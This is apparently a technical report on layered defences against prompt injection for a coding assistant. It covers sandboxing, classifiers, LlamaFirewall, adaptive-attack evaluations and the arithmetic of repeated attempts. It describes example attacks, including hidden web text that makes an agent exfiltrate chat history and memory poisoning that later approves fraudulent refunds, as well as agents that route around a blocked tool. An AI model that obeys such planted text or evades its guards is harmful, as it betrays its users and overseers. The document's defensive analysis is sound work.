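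|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rules | 54.8% | 100% |
| Language model | 50.6% | 92.1% |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 100% |

The hybrid did exactly as well as the rules alone because the router never called the language model in 744 runs. The study did not test a version that always ran both checks, so it does not show how much the language model could have added.

The checks can also run at the same time. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a service that does this, so the total delay is that of the slowest check. However, the customer pays for every check on every request. For the coding assistant, it makes sense to run the fast checks together on all untrusted text and save the slow one for consequential tool calls.

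Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or publishing a release, need the strictest review. They should always go through the slow check and then to a person, even if earlier checks scored them as harmless. Chu also includes mandatory human review of irreversible actions in a minimal set of defences for agents.

The company also has to decide what happens when a check gives no answer. In the tests on new cases, the language model acting as guard failed to return a valid response in 33 of 744 runs, and the system let the original text through. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also overload guardrails on purpose. If a detector is unavailable, the assistant can reasonably continue to run scripts that have passed the static check, because the sandbox still limits the harm. Before an irreversible action, the orchestrator should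 treat a missing answer as a refusal.

### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the model yields to 10% of attacks and the detector misses 50%. (Both figures are invented, and both are rates for a single attempt.) Multiplying them gives a success rate of 5%, but this is correct only if the two failures are independent. The general rule is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(model yields) × P(detector misses, given that the model yields)

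If 10% of attacks beat the model and the detector misses 90% of those, 9% of all attacks succeed. The detector's overall miss rate can still be 50% if it does better on the attacks that the model resists. The next table divides 100 attacks into four groups. In every row, 10 attacks beat the model and the detector misses 50 of the 100.

| Relationship between the failures | Model yields, detector misses | Model yields, detector catches | Model resists, detector misses | Model resists, detector catches |
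|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Independent | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Closely related | 9 | 1 | 41 | 49 |
| Worst case | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

The true success rate could therefore be between 0 and 10%. In the worst case, the detector catches half of all attacks but adds no protection.

Layers often fail together because the same quality helps an attack get past both. An injection that reads like a normal reproduction step is more likely to work on the model and harder for a text classifier to detect. A probe that reads the assistant's own activations may have a similar problem, because it depends on how the assistant represents the text. The firewall does not process the report's text, so better wording cannot help the attacker get past it. Of two detectors, the company should prefer the one that catches more of the attacks that succeed against its model, even if its overall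 detection rate is lower. The defender's odds also get worse when an attacker can make repeated attempts.

### LlamaFirewall, layer by layer

LlamaFirewall is one of the few systems with published results for its layers both separately and combined. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) present it in *LlamaFirewall* as a "final layer of defense" and report that Meta uses it in production. It contains CodeShield, PromptGuard 2 (the classifier whose delays appear above) and AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's actions against the user's goal.

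Meta gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads a blog containing hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. If PromptGuard detects the injection, LlamaFirewall drops the page. If not, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when it starts to summarise the chat history, before it sends anything.

The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) relays the attack success rates on AgentDojo:

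| Scanners | Attack success rate | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 57% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 84% |
| Both | 1.75% | 90% |

If the scanners failed independently, the combined attack success rate would be 17.6% × (7.5 / 17.6) × (2.9 / 17.6), or about 1.2%. AlignmentCheck alone let through about 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the measured combined rate was higher than 1.2%, which implies that it let through 23% of those that PromptGuard missed. The difference is small and may be partly chance, but it fits the idea that some attacks are hard for both scanners to detect.

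The results also show that a layer may add little to a stack that already works. On its own, PromptGuard prevented 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Added to AlignmentCheck, it prevented 40% of the few that remained, which lowered the overall success rate by only 1.15 percentage points.

The layers also overlap imperfectly because they detect different things. PromptGuard is designed to detect the phrasing of jailbreaks. Meta's overview lists only AlignmentCheck as a defence against injections that change the agent's goal in ordinary language, such as a travel site's request to send the customer's passport scans first. A company that installed both scanners would effectively have one layer against these attacks. PromptGuard's focus on jailbreak phrasing may explain why it did so much better on Meta's private test set, where *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that it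 detected 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

According to Luna Dong's summary of the paper, the combined result did not include CodeShield. The 90% reduction is therefore not an estimate for all three scanners, or for attacks on generated code.

### How false alarms and lost work accumulate

Every check that can block an attack will also block some harmless work. If one check has a false-positive rate of 5% and another has 1%, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless cases that at least one of them flags is:

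1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%

If one check wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and another wrongly flags 1%, a system that raises an alarm when either check does will flag between 5% and 6% of them. Adding a precise check to a noisy one therefore adds few false alarms. But five independent checks with a false-positive rate of 2% each would together flag 9.6% of harmless cases. Since attacks are rare, most of the extra alarms will be false.

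Scanners can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, and false-positive rates do not measure how much. Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the two scanners reduced benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, from 47.7% to 42.7% on AgentDojo. The agent lost about one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

A filter can sharply reduce a system's usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter for incoming text, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The benchmark's adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place. A company whose model already resists most attacks could easily lose more from such a filter than it gains.

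Some losses do not appear in the usual measures. *SecFid* examines whether a defended model still processes an injected sentence as part of the user's material. In one example, the model must translate product reviews, one of which contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. A good translation includes that instruction, so a model that leaves it out resists the attack but translates the review incompletely. The coding assistant could make the same mistake with a bug report about an injection flaw in the company's own product. The utility tests should therefore include reports in which the suspicious text is what the engineer needs to read.

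### What each defence costs

Protection usually reduces utility, but training can be an exception. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised utility under attack from 24.8% to 31.8%. Adding preference training reduced the attack success rate to zero but lowered utility to 28.2%. These are small differences on a weak model, and the uncertainty ranges for utility overlap.

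The next table brings together the costs of the four defences. The figures come from particular systems and tests, so they indicate scale only.

| | Isolation | Static analysis | Anomaly detection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Start-up of the sandbox, then usually little | Under 0.1 seconds for a quick scan; about 45 seconds for a deep one | About 5 milliseconds for a simple detector; a full model call for an auditor | None when the model runs |
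| Compute | Small, plus a separate host | Small, on ordinary processors | From almost nothing to a second large model | 56 GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model with published attacks; far more for a live game |
| Upkeep | Prompt patches; new tests after each configuration change | Lists of approved packages, sources and sinks | New labels and thresholds whenever normal use changes | New training when the company changes its base model or finds new attacks |
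| Lost utility | Tasks that need blocked sites or software | Legitimate code that the analyser rejects or a repair breaks | False alarms; from 5 to 35 percentage points in the two tests above | Under 1 percentage point in the best case; near-total refusal in the worst |
| Access to weights | Not needed for the tool runner | Not needed | Needed only to read activations | Needed |
| Kind of assurance | An enforced limit, subject to bugs and configuration errors | A proof for restricted languages; otherwise a search for known problems | A statistical limit on false alarms, with no guarantee about missed attacks | Measured resistance to the attacks in the test |

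Isolation has the best combination of low overhead and strong assurance, so teams should start there whether or not they hold the model's weights. Static analysis of short scripts also adds little enough overhead to run every time. After that, the right choice depends on whether the team holds the weights.

### Two configurations

A team that uses a model through an API cannot confine the server, read activations or train the model as described above. It can still control everything the model's output reaches. A reasonable order for such a team is:

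1. Run generated code in a disposable microVM, restrict its network access and keep the repository token with a broker.
2. Check every script, package and patch with rules written for the company's own product.
3. Score strangers' text with a small classifier, and use an alarm to restrict the assistant's tools for that task instead of discarding the report.
4. Record every tool call, and have a language model compare consequential ones with the engineer's request.
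5. Require a person's approval for merges, releases and messages to anyone other than the engineer.

A team that uses a commercial model chooses a provider instead of training the model itself. The team should run its own attacks and ordinary tasks on each candidate model, and repeat them when the provider announces a change or the results start to drift. A strong commercial model may be harder to hijack than an open model that the team has trained, because the commercial developer can afford far more adversarial training.

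A team that has the model's weights should keep the same tool runner, static checks and approval rules. It also has to load the weights safely, confine the inference server and keep each user's cached prompts separate. It should next train the model with SecPO on the published injections, which adds no delay at run time and reduced utility only slightly in the tests. It can then replace the text classifier with a probe on the model's activations, since the model computes these anyway. Keeping the classifier alongside the probe would be worthwhile only if it caught attacks that got past both the model and the probe.

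Engineers can reduce the risk in either configuration by making specific requests, such as "reproduce this crash and propose a change to the parser" instead of "do what the report recommends". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully.

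### Updating the layers after a new attack

When someone finds a new attack, the company needs protection before it can retrain a model. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco handles this. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports and scores each for urgency:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

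T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack and responding to it. The score ranges from 0 to 5. For instance, a paper with T = 5, M = 3, S = 2 and E = 4 would score 3.5. Reports that score above a threshold go to a human analyst.

An analyst can respond quickly to a new attack technique by writing a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text. Cisco writes these rules in YARA, a language that originated in malware detection. Other software applies the technique to a collection of harmful requests to produce training examples for Cisco's detection models. The signature can block the known form of the attack while the models learn to recognise variations.

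A hasty rule can also disrupt customers' work, so Cisco runs each new signature against its whole store of prompts and examines every change in the results. It then tests the full system in a staging environment and releases the signature gradually.

New detection models go through a slower process that takes several days to several weeks. Cisco first runs a new model in shadow mode, where it scores live requests but cannot block them. The team compares the new model's false-positive rate, recall and number of alarms with those of the current version. Cisco never alters a released version, so it can return to the old one immediately if the new one causes trouble.

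These comparisons require accurate labels. If reviewers mislabel 1% of harmless prompts as attacks, the company cannot verify that a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Swanda and colleagues combine labels from several language models, signatures and people, and have people review uncertain cases first.

The paper describes a sensible process but gives no detection rates or response times to show how well it works. The coding assistant needs only a small version of this process. After the attack described above, the company could block the name `parsefix` within minutes, search old sessions for it and add the report to its tests. It could then retrain the probe and add the injection to the model's next round of training. The attacker can evade the block by renaming the package, so it is only a temporary measure while the company completes these slower steps.

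### Attacks with no published defence

Chu's survey of 116 papers maps gaps in research on defences along two axes. The first divides an agent system into seven parts: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside software and the governance of the whole. The second sorts attacks by how long they take to do harm, which may happen within a single model call, later in the same session or in another session. The last category covers gradual drift and backdoors that wait for a trigger.

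Of the 28 combinations, 7 had no published defence:

| Part of the system | Later in the session | In another session | Drift or dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| Tools | – | – | No defence |
| Coordination between agents | – | – | No defence |
| Outside software | – | No defence | No defence |

Chu writes that three of these seven gaps contain documented attacks, but the survey's own table shows papers in six of them. Either way, published defences concentrate on attacks that act quickly. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that continue into another session or lie dormant.

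One person classified all the papers used for the map. The map may understate coverage because the search largely excluded defences that companies use but have not published. It may also overstate coverage because it counts a combination as covered if a defence is claimed to address it, whether or not anyone has shown that the defence works.

Slow attacks are hard to detect because no single session contains the whole attack. In Chu's example, a customer-support agent reads a receipt with tiny hidden text instructing it to remember to approve one customer's refunds above $500 without checking them. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves this instruction from memory and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs show a routine enquiry in the first session and a routine refund in the second.

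Published defences against attacks on memory include access controls and records of where each note came from. The coding assistant can avoid most of the problem by keeping no notes from sessions that read strangers' text. If engineers want it to remember something, the orchestrator can ask an engineer to approve the note before saving it with its source.

Outside software is harder to manage because the company cannot do without it. A package may work normally for months before an update makes it malicious. The mirror should hold fixed versions, and someone should approve each update as if the package were new. These steps will not expose a backdoor already in an approved version, so the package should still run without credentials or internet access.

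## Testing the combined defence against attackers who adapt

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) come from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence first and revise each attack that fails. The company has to attack its own system in the same way to find out how well its layers work together.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Developers can see the public attack sets while they build a defence, so the defence may detect little more than the wording of those attacks. A low attack success rate (ASR) may also have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, the standard fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any filter would have looked excellent on that model.

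Testing a defence with a weak adaptive attack can be just as misleading as testing it with fixed attacks. On the SEP text tasks, Peng and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 28.9% of the time, and a simple adaptive attack only 5.5%. PISmith, the attacker they trained against the defence, succeeded on 94.0% of the same tasks.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The defences worked by changing the prompt, training the model, filtering text or relying on a hidden check. In their original evaluations, most had an attack success rate near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. PIGuard held up better than the other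 filters, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who were more successful than automated search. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The ASRs for the 12 defences cannot be compared with one another, because the researchers mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the resources a break would require. None of the 12 was a sandbox or a fixed rule about which actions an agent may take. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust low published ASRs for trained models and text detectors, but it is not evidence against the coding assistant's firewall or credential broker.

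### Defences tested this way since

*AutoDojo* tested ten defences on five models, with an attacker that could observe only which attempts succeeded. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, tested eight defences on tasks from three benchmarks that normally measure how capable agents are. The table gives the ASR under adaptive attack, with a dash where there is no comparable figure:

| Defence | How it works | Nasr and colleagues | *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | Wang and colleagues, AppWorld tasks |
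|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% | – | 25.0% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% | – | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% | 28.0% | – |
| Protect AI's detector | Filters incoming text | Over 90% | 15.4% | – |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% | – | 35.4% |
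| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% | – | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | Holds tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | – | 6.4% | 22.9% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | – | 7.7% | – |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from and restricts what it can influence | – | – | 0.0% |

The lower figures in the last two columns do not mean that the defences improved, because the tests used different models and tasks. *AutoDojo* also allowed six rounds of rewriting, while Wang and colleagues allowed 12. Meta-SecAlign's 2.1% comes from a different model that scored only 22.9% on the ordinary tasks, so the model may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

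Defences that restrict actions generally did better than those that assess text, which supports putting the firewall and the broker first. But they can also reduce benign utility. CaMeL lowered it from 82.5% to 33.7% on AppWorld, and Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the eight defences combined strong security with strong utility. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points in *AutoDojo*.

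Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent separately on a small open model. The attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it and 2.6% when they adapted the attack to it. The last figure is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they tried only one adapted attack, and the gentler wording they used to fool Progent probably also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. Progent also reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, but they report these weaknesses openly.

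Another comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences such as PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, which had done well on fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, compared with 420 for the fixed ones, so the gap may be exaggerated.

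### A test procedure for the coding assistant

The company should work on a copy of the system with fake credentials and take these steps in order:

1. State what the attacker knows and controls, and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Measure benign utility.
3. Attack each layer alone.
4. Attack the whole system.
5. Remove one layer at a time and attack again.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or the rules.

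For these tests, the attacker should know the model, the design of every layer and the engineer's request. The attacker should be able to write anything in a bug report but not change the engineer's messages or the configuration. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per task, which is a sensible limit for testing an assistant that can read a company's source code.

The company also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues base this on what the author of a text has the authority to decide. A job applicant may claim in a CV to be a security expert, but has no authority to make the hiring decision. By the same rule, a stranger may describe a crash, even wrongly, but may not choose the company's dependencies. If the assistant adds the stranger's package because of the report, the attack has succeeded, even if the report's wording is innocent.

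The measured attack success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved a rate of only 29% as the attacker, which they attribute to its refusal to write injections. Three other models achieved at least 50%. A company that tested only with Luna would have thought its system much safer than it was.

The company should measure benign utility before running any attacks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero but also a benign utility of zero. The company should then run its attacks once with every defence switched off. In the Progent study, attacks on one of the three groups of tasks never worked even without a defence, so those tasks could not show whether Progent helped.

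Testers should test each layer alone, assuming that the others have failed. To test the sandbox and the broker, they can replace the model with a program that issues hostile commands, since a hijacked model might issue any of them. To test a detector, they should use tasks that were not in its training data and let the attacker see its scores. They should attack the adversarially trained model with the detectors switched off.

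A test of the whole system needs an attacker who adapts to all the layers together, because layers can fail on the same attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in coding environments, with and without probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without the probes, and in 4 with them. However, the attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

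To measure what each layer adds, the tester should remove one layer at a time and rerun the search for attacks after each removal, since the best attack may change. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 4 of 80 tasks when every layer is in place, 5 without the probe and 30 without adversarial training. The probe then adds little to this system. Removing the firewall might make no difference because no attack got that far. The company should judge the firewall by the test of that layer alone, because its purpose is to stop attacks that get past the others.

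Any change to a system, even to its settings, can affect how well it resists attacks. In Anthropic's coding tests, 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. In a browser, more attempts succeeded with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). Results from one use of a model may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but was often hijacked when it operated a graphical interface.

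The company should keep every successful attack and replay it against each new version, but it also needs to search for new attacks each time, because a fixed set doesn't adapt to changes in the defence. Outside testers can help with this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. At least some attacks succeeded against each model, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Models do improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.1 the developer's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

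### Recording which layer stopped an attack

An ASR measures how often attacks succeed, but not why the others failed. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (October 2026), Han places a recorder between the agent's software and the model. It saves everything the software sends and everything the model returns, and neither the agent nor the attacker can reach this record.

Han paired each of three agents with each of five models and ran 900 attacks on the 15 combinations. In each attack, another agent with a valid login sent a task designed to make the target install a program that would leak decoy files.

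| Outcome | What stopped the attack | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | The model | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped | The model | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | The agent's software | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained the files | Nothing | 243 | 27.0% |

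The model stopped 575 of the 657 failed attacks, which the attack success rate (ASR) of 27.0% does not show. The ASR also depended on the agent. With the same five models, it was 12% for Hermes, 24% for OpenClaw and 45% for Claude Code.

Han traced part of this difference to a warning that Hermes adds to messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. In a test of one model against one attack, the model refused all 20 times when the warning was present, but 60% of attacks succeeded when Han replaced it with a neutral note. In a similar test, adding a warning to a malicious tool's description reduced the attack success rate from 95% to zero.

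In one combination, the model complied with every attack and OpenClaw blocked them all. More often, a blocked model tried another route, such as writing a file through the terminal after the file tool rejected the request. A ban on one tool is therefore much weaker than a sandbox that covers every route to the same action.

These attacks did not adapt, and Han designed them to produce a variety of outcomes, so 27.0% does not estimate the risk in practice. The samples for the warnings are also small. With 20 runs, an ASR of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The warnings resemble spotlighting, which failed badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. The orchestrator should still label untrusted text because labels add almost no overhead, but the company should expect them to be less effective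 against an attacker who knows about them.

The method is more useful to the company than the percentages. A recorder between the orchestrator and the inference server would show whether a low attack success rate depends almost entirely on the model. If it does, changing the model could remove most of the protection.

### How small chances add up

By the formula for ASR@k, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 800 is:

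1 − 0.999^800 = 1 − 0.449 = 55.1%

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 800 | 55.1% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

Attack success rates (ASRs) usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an ASR of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. For Opus 5, the ASR was 0.56% per attempt across 40 coding scenarios. If attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios within 200 attempts, but they succeeded in only 13.

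This is probably because some tasks are easy to attack while nearly every attack fails on others, so the average describes neither kind. The company should report the share of tasks where at least one attack succeeded within the full number of attempts, then examine those tasks individually.

### What ending access after an alarm changes

The attacker cannot make 800 attempts if the first alarm ends access. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding unseen, a 50% chance of raising an alarm and a 45% chance of failing quietly. Only a quiet failure lets the attacker try again, with the same odds as before. If s is the chance of eventual success:

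s = 0.05 + 0.45 × s

s = 0.05 / 0.55 = 9.1%

Without the alarm, an attacker with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. With it, the attacker's chance of succeeding before an alarm stops them is s = p / (p + a), where p is the chance of success on each attempt and a is the chance of an alarm. If p is 0.1% and a is 50%, s is 0.2%, compared with 55.1% for 800 attempts without alarms. A detector that misses half of all attempts can therefore be very valuable if the company acts on its alarms immediately.

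This calculation fails if the attacker can return under a new account, which is usually free to create on a public bug tracker. Each account gives another 9.1% chance, so eight accounts give a 53% chance of success and 20 give 85%.

It also fails if the attacker plants text where other people's assistants will read it, such as on a web page or in a package's documentation. Anthropic points out that one such text can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker is not a user of any of these assistants, so the defender cannot stop the attack by ending the attacker's access. Suppose 100 assistants each read the text once, independently and with the same odds as above. About 50 raise an alarm and about five are hijacked undetected. The chance that at least one is hijacked undetected is 99.4%.

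The company should therefore respond to the text as well as the account. After an alarm, the orchestrator can hold similar reports from any account until someone reads them, and limit how many reports from new accounts the assistant processes each day. Sharing the text with other companies would help protect their assistants.

Alarms also cannot detect an attacker practising in private. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. But if the company runs an openly published model, an attacker can rehearse on a copy and send only the best attack. The company should count these rehearsals in the number of attempts its tests allow, even if the live system would cut off an attacker after one or two.

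### What a credible report of a defence must state

The company can apply the same standard to its own tests and to a vendor's claims. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automatic judges as well as defences, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Han had a model judge each of 900 outcomes twice, and people decided the 94 cases where the two judgements differed or were inconclusive.

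| A credible report states | Sign of a weak report |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knew, controlled and could observe | The attacker knew nothing about the defence, yet the report presents the result as a worst case |
| The number of attempts per task, and the ASR after one attempt and after all of them | A single average over all attempts |
| The ASR on the same model and tasks without the defence | Attacks that rarely worked in the first place |
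| Benign utility and false alarms, with and without the defence | An ASR alone |
| How the attacks adapted to this defence, and whether skilled people also tried | A public set of fixed attacks, or an attacker model that often refused |
| How the testers identified a success, and how many outcomes a person checked | One language model judged everything |
| The number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals | A claim of perfect security from 20 runs |
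| Results for each layer alone, for the whole system and with each layer removed | One figure for the whole product |
| The exact model, settings, rules and date | Results from an earlier version or a different use |
| What happens after an alarm, and whether the attacker can return | The assumption that one alarm stops an attacker for good |
| Who ran the test, who paid for it and what it left out | A count of failed attacks offered as proof that none will succeed |
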